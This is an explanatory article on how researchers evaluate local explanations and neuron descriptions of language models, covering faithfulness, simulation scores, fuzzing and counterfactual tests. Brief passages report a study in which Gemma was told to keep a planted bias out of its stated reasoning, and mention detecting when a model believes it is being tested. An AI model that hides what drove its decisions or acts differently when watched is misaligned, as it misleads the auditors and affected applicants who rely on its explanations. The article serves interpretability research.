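# Using language models to evaluate local explanations of model behaviour

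## What a local explanation is and what makes it accurate

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output from a particular input. Developers and auditors use local explanations to look for errors and hidden biases in language models, and users rely on them when deciding whether to trust an answer. Because an explanation can read well and still be wrong, researchers test explanations, and they increasingly use a second language model for part of the testing. The second model might predict the first model's behaviour from the explanation or judge the explanation itself.

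In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked language models to act as loan officers and decide on invented applications. One applicant earned $197,930 a year, had a credit score of 743 and wanted to borrow $73,937 for a vacation. Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected the application. In the reasoning it generated before its decision, it described the vacation as "a significant red flag". The researchers also gave the model a version in more formal English, with the same finances, loan amount and purpose. For example, "I've been pretty good about handling my money" became "I have been diligently managing my finances". Gemma approved this version, and in its new reasoning the applicant's financial strength outweighed any concern about the vacation.

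The remark about the red flag is a local explanation, because it concerns only this applicant's rejection. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for a model M's output M(x) on a given input x, and a global explanation as one that describes how M works regardless of the input. Some explanations fall in between and cover a group of cases, such as all the applications that a model wrongly approved.

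"Gemma 3 27B favours formally worded applications" is a global claim. Arcuschin and colleagues support it with an average over 1,490 pairs of applications, in which formal wording raised the approval rate by 4.4 percentage points. That average does not answer the local question of why the model rejected this application. An effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged, and the researchers sampled the model's answers with some randomness, so the model may have rejected this application by chance. To find out, someone has to test this application, preferably several times.

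Neuron explanations are also global. They describe what a neuron, one of the small computing units inside a model, responds to across all texts. Researchers usually score a description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on text that was not used to write it.

### Four kinds of local explanation

Many older methods give each input word a number that estimates how much it contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reviews several ways to obtain these numbers. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's internal representation. A third is to fit a simple, readable model that imitates the original on inputs similar to this one, and a fourth is to average the difference a word makes across many combinations of the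 other words. For the rejected loan, such a method might give a high number to "vacation" or to "pretty good". Scoring words one at a time can't show that a combination of words mattered. For example, when a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, a name may matter only because it occurs in both, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

Free-text reasons are easier to read. In what Sun calls "predict-then-explain", the model produces an answer from the input, then generates a reason from both the input and the answer. The reason can draw on knowledge that is not in the input. This method does not guarantee that the computation behind the reason resembles the computation behind the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that a language model has no access to the process that generated its answer, which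 makes real introspection unlikely.

In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps first and then generates its answer from the input and those steps, as Gemma did with the loan. Researchers introduced the technique to make models better at hard problems, but it also provided a form of explanation. Because the answer depends on the written steps, a chain of thought can help cause the answer as well as describe the reasoning behind it. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish "explanatory" faithfulness, which is whether the text describes the model's reasoning correctly, from "causal" faithfulness, which is whether the text helped to produce the answer. Only explanatory faithfulness applies to every kind of explanation covered here.

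The newest kind describes a single activation, which is the long list of numbers that one layer of a model holds at one position in the text it is reading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a copy of a language model to turn one activation into a few short passages of English. They applied it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse that closes with "grab it", and the resulting text pointed to a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". Such a description is local in a very narrow sense because it covers only one layer at one position. It may report what the activation contains without indicating which part of the output, if any, depends on it.

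### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be good, faithfulness and plausibility, and later papers have kept these terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) similarly defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding.

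Suppose the wording did change the decision on the loan. "Rejected because the money is for a vacation" is then plausible but unfaithful. A human loan officer might well give that reason, but the model approved the same vacation when the applicant asked for it in better prose. "Rejected because the applicant wrote casually" is faithful because it identifies what changed the decision, but it is implausible because few readers would believe that a loan of $73,937 depended on writing style.

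In the real case, the vacation may have mattered as well. A casually worded request for money to repair a roof might have succeeded, in which case the model's stated reason would be incomplete rather than false. The two versions also differ in more than tone. In the formal one, the trip is a chance for "my family and me" to recharge, while in the casual one the writer looks forward to "some great times". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

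A model can also give a wrong answer with a faithful explanation of how it got there, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. If a model rejects a creditworthy applicant over a turn of phrase, the decision is bad, but "the applicant wrote casually" may still be an accurate account of it. Plausibility depends on the reader. A layperson may find a medical explanation persuasive because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor sees the flaw in it at once.

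"Faithfulness" has a second meaning that can cause confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in research on hallucination, the term often refers to whether an output stays true to what the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to a document in that sense without revealing anything about how the model wrote it.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about computation

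The definition of faithfulness does not specify what a model's "reasoning process" is, and some explanations include more claims about it than others. Some include only a claim about behaviour, such as that the answer would have been different without certain words. Anyone who can run the model can test such a claim without knowing how the model works internally.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their whole definition of faithfulness on claims of this type. On their account, people who read a faithful explanation should become better at anticipating the model's answers to similar inputs. If a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, then age mattered, and a faithful explanation ought to mention it. The same applies to factors that an explanation rules out. If a model's explanation attributes a hiring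 decision to experience and not to gender, a reader will expect the decision to stay the same when only the candidate's gender is changed.

Other explanations make a claim about what happens between input and output. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and answers "Austin". One explanation is that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas. A model that had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would give the same answer, so the answer alone cannot confirm this explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts how researchers tested it on Claude Haiku 3.5. When they replaced the internal feature associated with Texas with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the explanation, but some doubt remains because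 the researchers had located the features in a substitute model that they had trained to imitate the original.

Evaluators often test a model's behaviour and draw conclusions about its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the field does this on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that this assumption fits language models badly, since the same model can give different answers to an identical prompt. The assumption can also fail because models that reason differently can make the same predictions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions, compares approval rates for applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names, and also studies the model's internals, because a model that makes even-handed decisions may still be biased internally.

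How much the mechanism matters depends on who wants the explanation. A rejected applicant mainly wants to know what to change, and a correct claim about the model's behaviour is enough for that. An auditor who worries about how the model will act in untested conditions has more reason to care about the mechanism.

### The missing answer key

Evaluators cannot directly compare an explanation with a model's true reasons, so they check it against something else that they can observe or control. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if researchers could extract the true importance of every input feature from a black-box model, the model would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation. Descriptions of activations have the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want to know when a model believes that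 someone is testing it, but they concede that they cannot observe such beliefs directly.

Evaluators most often check an explanation by editing the input, running the target model again and comparing its measured behaviour with what the explanation implies. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), for example, checks explanations against the measured effects of edits to prompts. A failed check can be hard to interpret, which Akhavan Rahnama calls the "blame problem". For example, an explanation might mark a bird's body as the reason why an image classifier output "bird", yet the classifier still outputs "bird" after the evaluator blanks out the body. The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may behave erratically on a picture with a part missing. A similar problem arises with text. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a language model may go on classifying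 the sentiment of a passage after the evaluator has removed every word that expresses sentiment, and removing a single comma can change an answer.

Planting a cause comes closest to providing a known correct explanation to check against. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote biases into Gemma's instructions and, in half the cases, told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning. They then knew of at least one influence that an honest account should include. But an instruction to favour some applicants does not prove that the bias decided any particular application, and a planted cause may be cruder than those a model learns in training.

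Evaluators can also use activations to check an explanation, especially its claims about the model's internals. They can change an activation and observe the output, as in the Dallas case. If the explanation describes a single activation, a second model can try to reconstruct that activation from the description alone, and the evaluator measures how close the reconstruction is to the original. Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, since a description may contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does.

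Finally, people can mark the words they think justify an answer, or rate the reasons a model gives. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this as a test of faithfulness because people could judge faithfulness only if they already understood the model, so their ratings measure plausibility. People will tend to give a low rating to an accurate explanation of a bad decision.

Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to distrust, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

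### The roles in an evaluation

The target model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, which in the loan case is Gemma. The explainer, which produces the explanation, can be the target model itself, another language model, or an algorithm that assigns weights to words.

A simulator reads the explanation and predicts what the target model will do, for instance whether it will approve the formally worded application. The evaluator then runs the target model and counts how often the simulator was right. (Mayne and colleagues call the target the "reference model" and the simulator the "predictor model".) A model that rebuilds an activation from its description is also a simulator, but it predicts numbers instead of a decision. A judge reads the explanation and returns a verdict or a rating. It need not make a prediction, so running the target model cannot directly prove it wrong.

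In the first simulation tests, researchers asked people to reproduce a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. Sun notes that human evaluation takes so much time and money that researchers often restrict it to a small subset of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested five simulators on 18 target models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with and without the explanation, which required more than a million predictions.

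## How a language model scores a neuron explanation

The best-known use of a language model as a simulator is to score neuron explanations. A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many for people to write and check a description of each one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated both tasks in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and then to score each description. Researchers still use this procedure, and they have developed many later scoring methods in response to its weaknesses.

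### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers run the target model on a large collection of text and record how strongly one neuron activates at each token (a word or part of a word). The explainer then receives the excerpts on which the neuron activated most strongly, along with the activations, and writes a short description such as "years, specifically four-digit years". According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 received five excerpts at this stage and five to ten new ones at the next.

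In the second step GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It reads the description and a new excerpt, without the neuron's real activations, and predicts an activation for every token. The evaluator then compares the predictions with the real activations by calculating their Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

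Here $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the prediction, and a bar marks an average over all tokens in the test excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and a score near 0 means they have little or no linear relation.

Suppose the test text contains the tokens "born", "in", "1984", "or" and "85", with true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Given the description "four-digit years", the simulator predicts 0, 1, 7, 0 and 0. The true activations average 2 and the predictions average 1.6. Subtracting the averages leaves −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0 for the true activations and −1.6, −0.6, 5.4, −1.6 and −1.6 for the predictions. The products of these pairs add up to 40, and the squares add up to 48 and 37.2. The score is 40 divided by the square root of 48 × 37.2, or about 0.95. The simulator missed "85" because the description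 leaves out two-digit years, but this lowers the score only slightly because the one strong activation dominates the sum. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predictions of 0, 10, 70, 0 and 0 would give the same result.

The choice of test excerpts matters because most neurons activate rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no strong activation to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the OpenAI team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly with random excerpts.

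A high correlation shows that a description predicts when a neuron activates, but it leaves open what the neuron does to the output. For that, Bills and colleagues proposed ablation scoring. The evaluator replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the target model's next-token probabilities move:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

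$D_{\text{simulated}}$ is the average distance between the model's normal probabilities and those it produces with the simulated activations. $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the same distance when the evaluator fixes the neuron at its average activation instead. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average activation scores 0. Because this test takes a lot of computation, the team relied mostly on correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

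In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger target models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only captures a correlation. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

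*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) used a weaker model than GPT-4 as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not provide GPT-4's token probabilities, which the method needs. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several model agents describe neurons that respond to more than one thing, still uses the same scoring formula, the correlation between simulated and true activations.

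### An audit of the highest-scoring descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident. About 1,700 descriptions, roughly 0.6% of the total, had scored 0.8 or more, and the researchers sampled 300 of these. They read each one as a strict claim that the neuron activates on all the texts that fit the description and on no others.

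To check the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second half, they searched a large body of text for token sequences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 classify whether each one fit. They then calculated precision, the share of texts fitting the description that activated the neuron, and recall, the share of activating texts that fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron with the description "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

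Explanations with these errors can still get high simulation scores because the original test used only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The description's precision is 0.5, but the test can detect the mistake only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

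The audit was stricter than OpenAI's original claim in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that a description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover may explain part of the low recall. They can't explain the low precision, since a threshold of zero made it easier for a neuron to count as active on a word such as "Thursday".

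Huang and colleagues also tested whether the target model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. They ran the model on one prompt while giving selected neurons the activations they had on another, which they call an interchange intervention. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

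The researchers grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those related to numbers, verbs or locations, and chose tasks that depend on each concept, including converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They then swapped the activations of a growing percentage of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose descriptions had the highest scores. On most tasks this had about as much effect as swapping neurons chosen at random, though descriptions related to numbers did better than chance. In every case, they got much larger effects when they ignored the descriptions and chose neurons that activated strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words.

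That comparison strengthens the result because it shows that the layers contained more influential neurons that the descriptions failed to pick out. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Even in the first layer, most of the effect was spread over hundreds of neurons, so a perfect description of one neuron might explain very little about an output.

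### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. But a single autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, and simulation takes too much compute to score that many descriptions on more than a few texts each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests that need less compute, in which the scoring model mostly answers yes or no.

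In a detection test, the scorer reads a description and five short texts, and decides for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. For the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer should answer yes if the marks surround "tight end" in a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski, and no if they surround "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches.

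The two kinds of text often come in unequal numbers. In an earlier version of this work, published in July 2024, the research group EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples per feature. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{non-activating texts rejected}}{\text{all non-activating texts}}\right)$$

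A scorer that accepts 45 of the 50 activating texts and rejects 12 of the 20 other texts gets (0.90 + 0.60) / 2, or 0.75. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with the open model Llama 70B would cost $676 by fuzzing, $588 by detection and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well the descriptions of 81 features fit about 700 texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so by this measure the two cheaper methods do about as well as simulation or better. However, the raters saw fewer than ten texts per feature on average, so they could have missed the same rare errors that a small simulation test misses.

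The tests can give the same description very different scores. A feature described as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily confirm that a marked string is a web address, but predicting which parts of the address will activate the feature is hard. Another feature, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague for it to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason. Fuzzing scores need particular care because Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that rules which don't use the description can outperform language models on stored fuzzing tests.

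### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "stop" after "don't" is too narrow. Simulation is poor at detecting that the first is too broad because few test excerpts contain "stop" in other contexts, so the simulator can predict a high activation for every "stop" and still score well.

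*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested which metrics catch each kind of error. Both tests started from correct labels, which recorded whether a neuron's concept was present in each input. The missing labels test deleted a random half of the positive labels, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised ones.

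Five of 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the overlap between activating and labelled inputs, divided by all inputs in either group) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers also used neurons whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, to measure how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. The table gives the results for some common metrics. The first two columns of numbers show how often the score fell on real neurons, and the last column has a maximum of 1.

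| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Ranking of known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

Correlation is therefore sound, but researchers usually combine it with top-and-random sampling, which is unsound. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in high-scoring descriptions.

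Balanced accuracy barely penalizes an overly broad description when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, and a description covers all of those texts plus an equal number of others. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5, but the wrongly included texts make up only about 0.1% of the non-activating ones, so balanced accuracy drops by just 0.0005. Detection has the same problem if its non-activating texts are a random sample, because 20 random texts will seldom include one that the description wrongly covers. EleutherAI tried a harder test, using non-activating texts that activate a similar feature.

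These checks cover only how the score is calculated. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient. A metric that passes can still give a good description a poor score if the simulator misinterprets the description.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses several scores, so that a low score indicates a particular fault. For "clarity", a language model writes new texts from the description, and the evaluator checks whether they activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. For "responsiveness", a language model rates natural texts for the presence of the concept, and the evaluator makes the same comparison between texts with and without it. Both scores equal |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. "Purity" uses the same ratings to measure how far strong activations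 are limited to texts with the concept, by averaging precision over all possible activation thresholds.

One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity because it was close to the real concept. It scored low on clarity because texts written from the word "belt" alone did not reliably activate the feature.

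Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that another team had produced with a model trained to achieve high simulation scores. Many had high simulation scores but low purity, meaning the neurons also activated strongly on texts that didn't match their descriptions. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. These findings depend on ratings by GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it.

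### Scoring a description by its effects

The tests so far concern what activates a feature, but some features are easier to understand by what they do. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. To score a description of such effects, they let the target model write one text normally and another while they alter the feature. A scoring model then measures how probable the description is in light of each text:

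$$S = \text{average of } \left[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

Here $z$ is the description, and the average covers many prompts. The score is positive if the altered texts make the description easier to predict. For example, if altering the feature fills the output with talk of honours and scandals, the description "words associated with reputation" should become more probable. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to describe. The researchers therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they measure by how far each shifts the model's output probabilities.

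Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. A low fuzzing score can therefore mean that the feature needs a description of its effects, and it does not prove that the feature has no simple description. But the relationship was weak, and the experiment covered only one layer of one model.

The fourth score in FADE is also about effects. Puri and colleagues call it "faithfulness", but it measures only whether changing a feature can make the model write more about the described concept. They multiply the feature's activation by various factors and compare the highest share of outputs that contain the concept, $R_{\max}$, with the share when the feature is set to zero, $R_0$:

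$$\text{faithfulness score} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 2% of outputs with the feature at zero and in at most 18% at other values, the score is 0.16 / 0.98, or about 0.16. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B averaged about 0.16, and ordinary neurons averaged 0.01. Yet the same neurons had an average purity of 0.61, so their descriptions predicted activations far better than effects. The formula is somewhat unfair to neurons that suppress a concept, because it counts only increases. It also doesn't measure whether the altered model still writes sensible text.

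### How far the settings move the scores

Papers on sparse autoencoders often compare average scores to show that one design produces more understandable features than another. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the variation in these scores comes from the evaluation itself. They scored about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then repeated the process, changing one setting at a time: the collection of text, the random sample of activating texts, the explainer or the wording of the description.

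The researchers' main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean each feature kept its score when the setting changed. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

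| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores barely changed when the researchers reworded a description, as one would hope. But the ranking of features changed almost completely when they drew a new sample from the same collection of text. The ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

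The effect of changing the text collection is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code may rightly score differently on Wikipedia. But Van der Ben and colleagues point out that scores were also inconsistent between two general collections, the Pile and C4, where specialised features are a less likely explanation.

Fuzzing scores were unreliable no matter which setting changed, including the wording. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, but both results can be true because they compared features within one set-up and did not repeat the scoring with reworded descriptions. Still, a score that depends on phrasing is a poor basis for choosing between two descriptions of the same feature.

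For every metric and both models, the evaluation settings together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. In the simulation scores for Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. These percentages are approximate, and the study used only one scoring model and one layer of each target model. The study recommends repeating an evaluation on several random samples before attributing a difference in scores to the autoencoders.

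Averages over many features were much steadier than individual scores. The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across the four text collections, while individual features changed rank. Averages can help researchers compare whole sets of descriptions, but those who want to inspect or alter a particular feature have to rely on its individual score.

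## Predicting the model's answers to changed inputs

A local explanation concerns a single input, whereas evaluators can test a neuron description on any text. Evaluators already know the target model's answer to that single input, and the explanation often states it, so they change the input and have a simulator predict the new answer. The changed input is called a counterfactual, and an explanation has "counterfactual simulatability" if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to counterfactuals.

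In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

### The argument for the test

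The case for treating these predictions as a test of faithfulness has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation reveals what the model's decision depended on.
2. The decision depends on the same things when the input changes slightly.
3. A reader who knows what the decision depends on can predict the model's answers to slightly changed inputs better than a reader who does not.

If all three hold, a faithful explanation should improve a reader's predictions. Each of them has exceptions.

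An accurate explanation may not show what a decision depended on in a usable form. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe its computation perfectly, yet people can't predict its answers by reading them. A short explanation is easier to use but leaves things out. "Rejected because the applicant wrote casually" may be true of the loan application, but it does little to help someone predict the model's decision on an applicant who writes the same way but earns twice as much.

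A decision may also depend on different things once the input changes. Casual wording might matter only in borderline cases, so a richer applicant could write casually and still get the loan. The premise is most likely to hold for small changes. When Mayne and colleagues let counterfactuals differ from the original input in up to one, three or five features, explanations from the open model Qwen3 32B became less useful each time the limit rose.

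Finally, the reader may already know what is in the explanation. If a model predicts that a full-time executive earns over $50,000 a year and gives the person's job as the reason, most readers would have guessed that reason. The explanation may be true and still not improve their predictions, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

Evaluators usually want to infer from better predictions that an explanation is faithful, but that inference can also fail. Suppose a lender's model bases its decisions on postcode, but the explanation it gives cites income. If rich and poor people live in different areas, a reader who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. Only an unusual case, such as a high earner in a poor area, would show that the explanation is false. The result therefore depends heavily on which counterfactuals the evaluator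 chooses.

### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues were the first to measure the counterfactual simulatability of free-form natural-language explanations. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. Its explanation was that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.

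The researchers then had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation whose answers a reader could probably infer from it. One question was whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. Human readers inferred from the explanation that GPT-4, the target model, would answer "yes", but it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer.

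Readers disagree about how far an explanation extends, so the researchers asked them to infer an answer only if the explanation logically implied one. Readers had to accept the explanation's claims, however odd. If the explanation was that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should expect the model to answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. They could use their own knowledge for anything the explanation left out, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer, which left about 59% of the generated questions on StrategyQA.

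Their main measure is precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer}}{\text{questions on which the reader can infer an answer}}$$

If readers can infer an answer to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives that answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. The other four questions do not affect precision.

An explanation could score well on precision while covering very little ground. "Muslims do not consume pork" supports predictions about a narrow set of questions, whereas "Humans do not consume meat" supports predictions about Christians, Americans and children as well. Chen and colleagues measure this breadth as generality:

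$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of usable follow-up questions}$$

They calculated similarity in three ways, two based on shared words and phrases and one based on numerical representations of the questions' meaning. If three usable questions have pairwise similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and generality is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Precision on StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. The researchers considered this low for questions with only two possible answers. They expected chains of thought to do better than reasons written after the answer but found no clear difference. In a second task, the models chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post, and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. The two tasks are hard to compare because GPT-4 replaced the human readers in the second.

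To check that precision could detect a bad explanation, the researchers made each model justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. That is a large drop, but a justification of an answer the model did not choose is an unusually bad explanation.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the precision of explanations and their plausibility. For each question, they compared the precision of four explanations with human ratings of their plausibility, and the average correlation was 0.012. Noise in the ratings does not account for the result, because the raters' judgements correlated with one another at 0.388. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make its behaviour easier to predict. Precision did not correlate with generality either.

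Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% could be a large improvement or none. Many of the questions concern common knowledge, and a reader who assumed that GPT-4 would usually be right might have predicted its answers well without an explanation.

The other weakness is that some follow-up questions test knowledge of the world. Chen and colleagues' prompt for generating questions includes the example of whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The model's answer is "no", because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The suggested follow-up is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, and the expected answer is "yes", because a bill also weighs about 1 gram.

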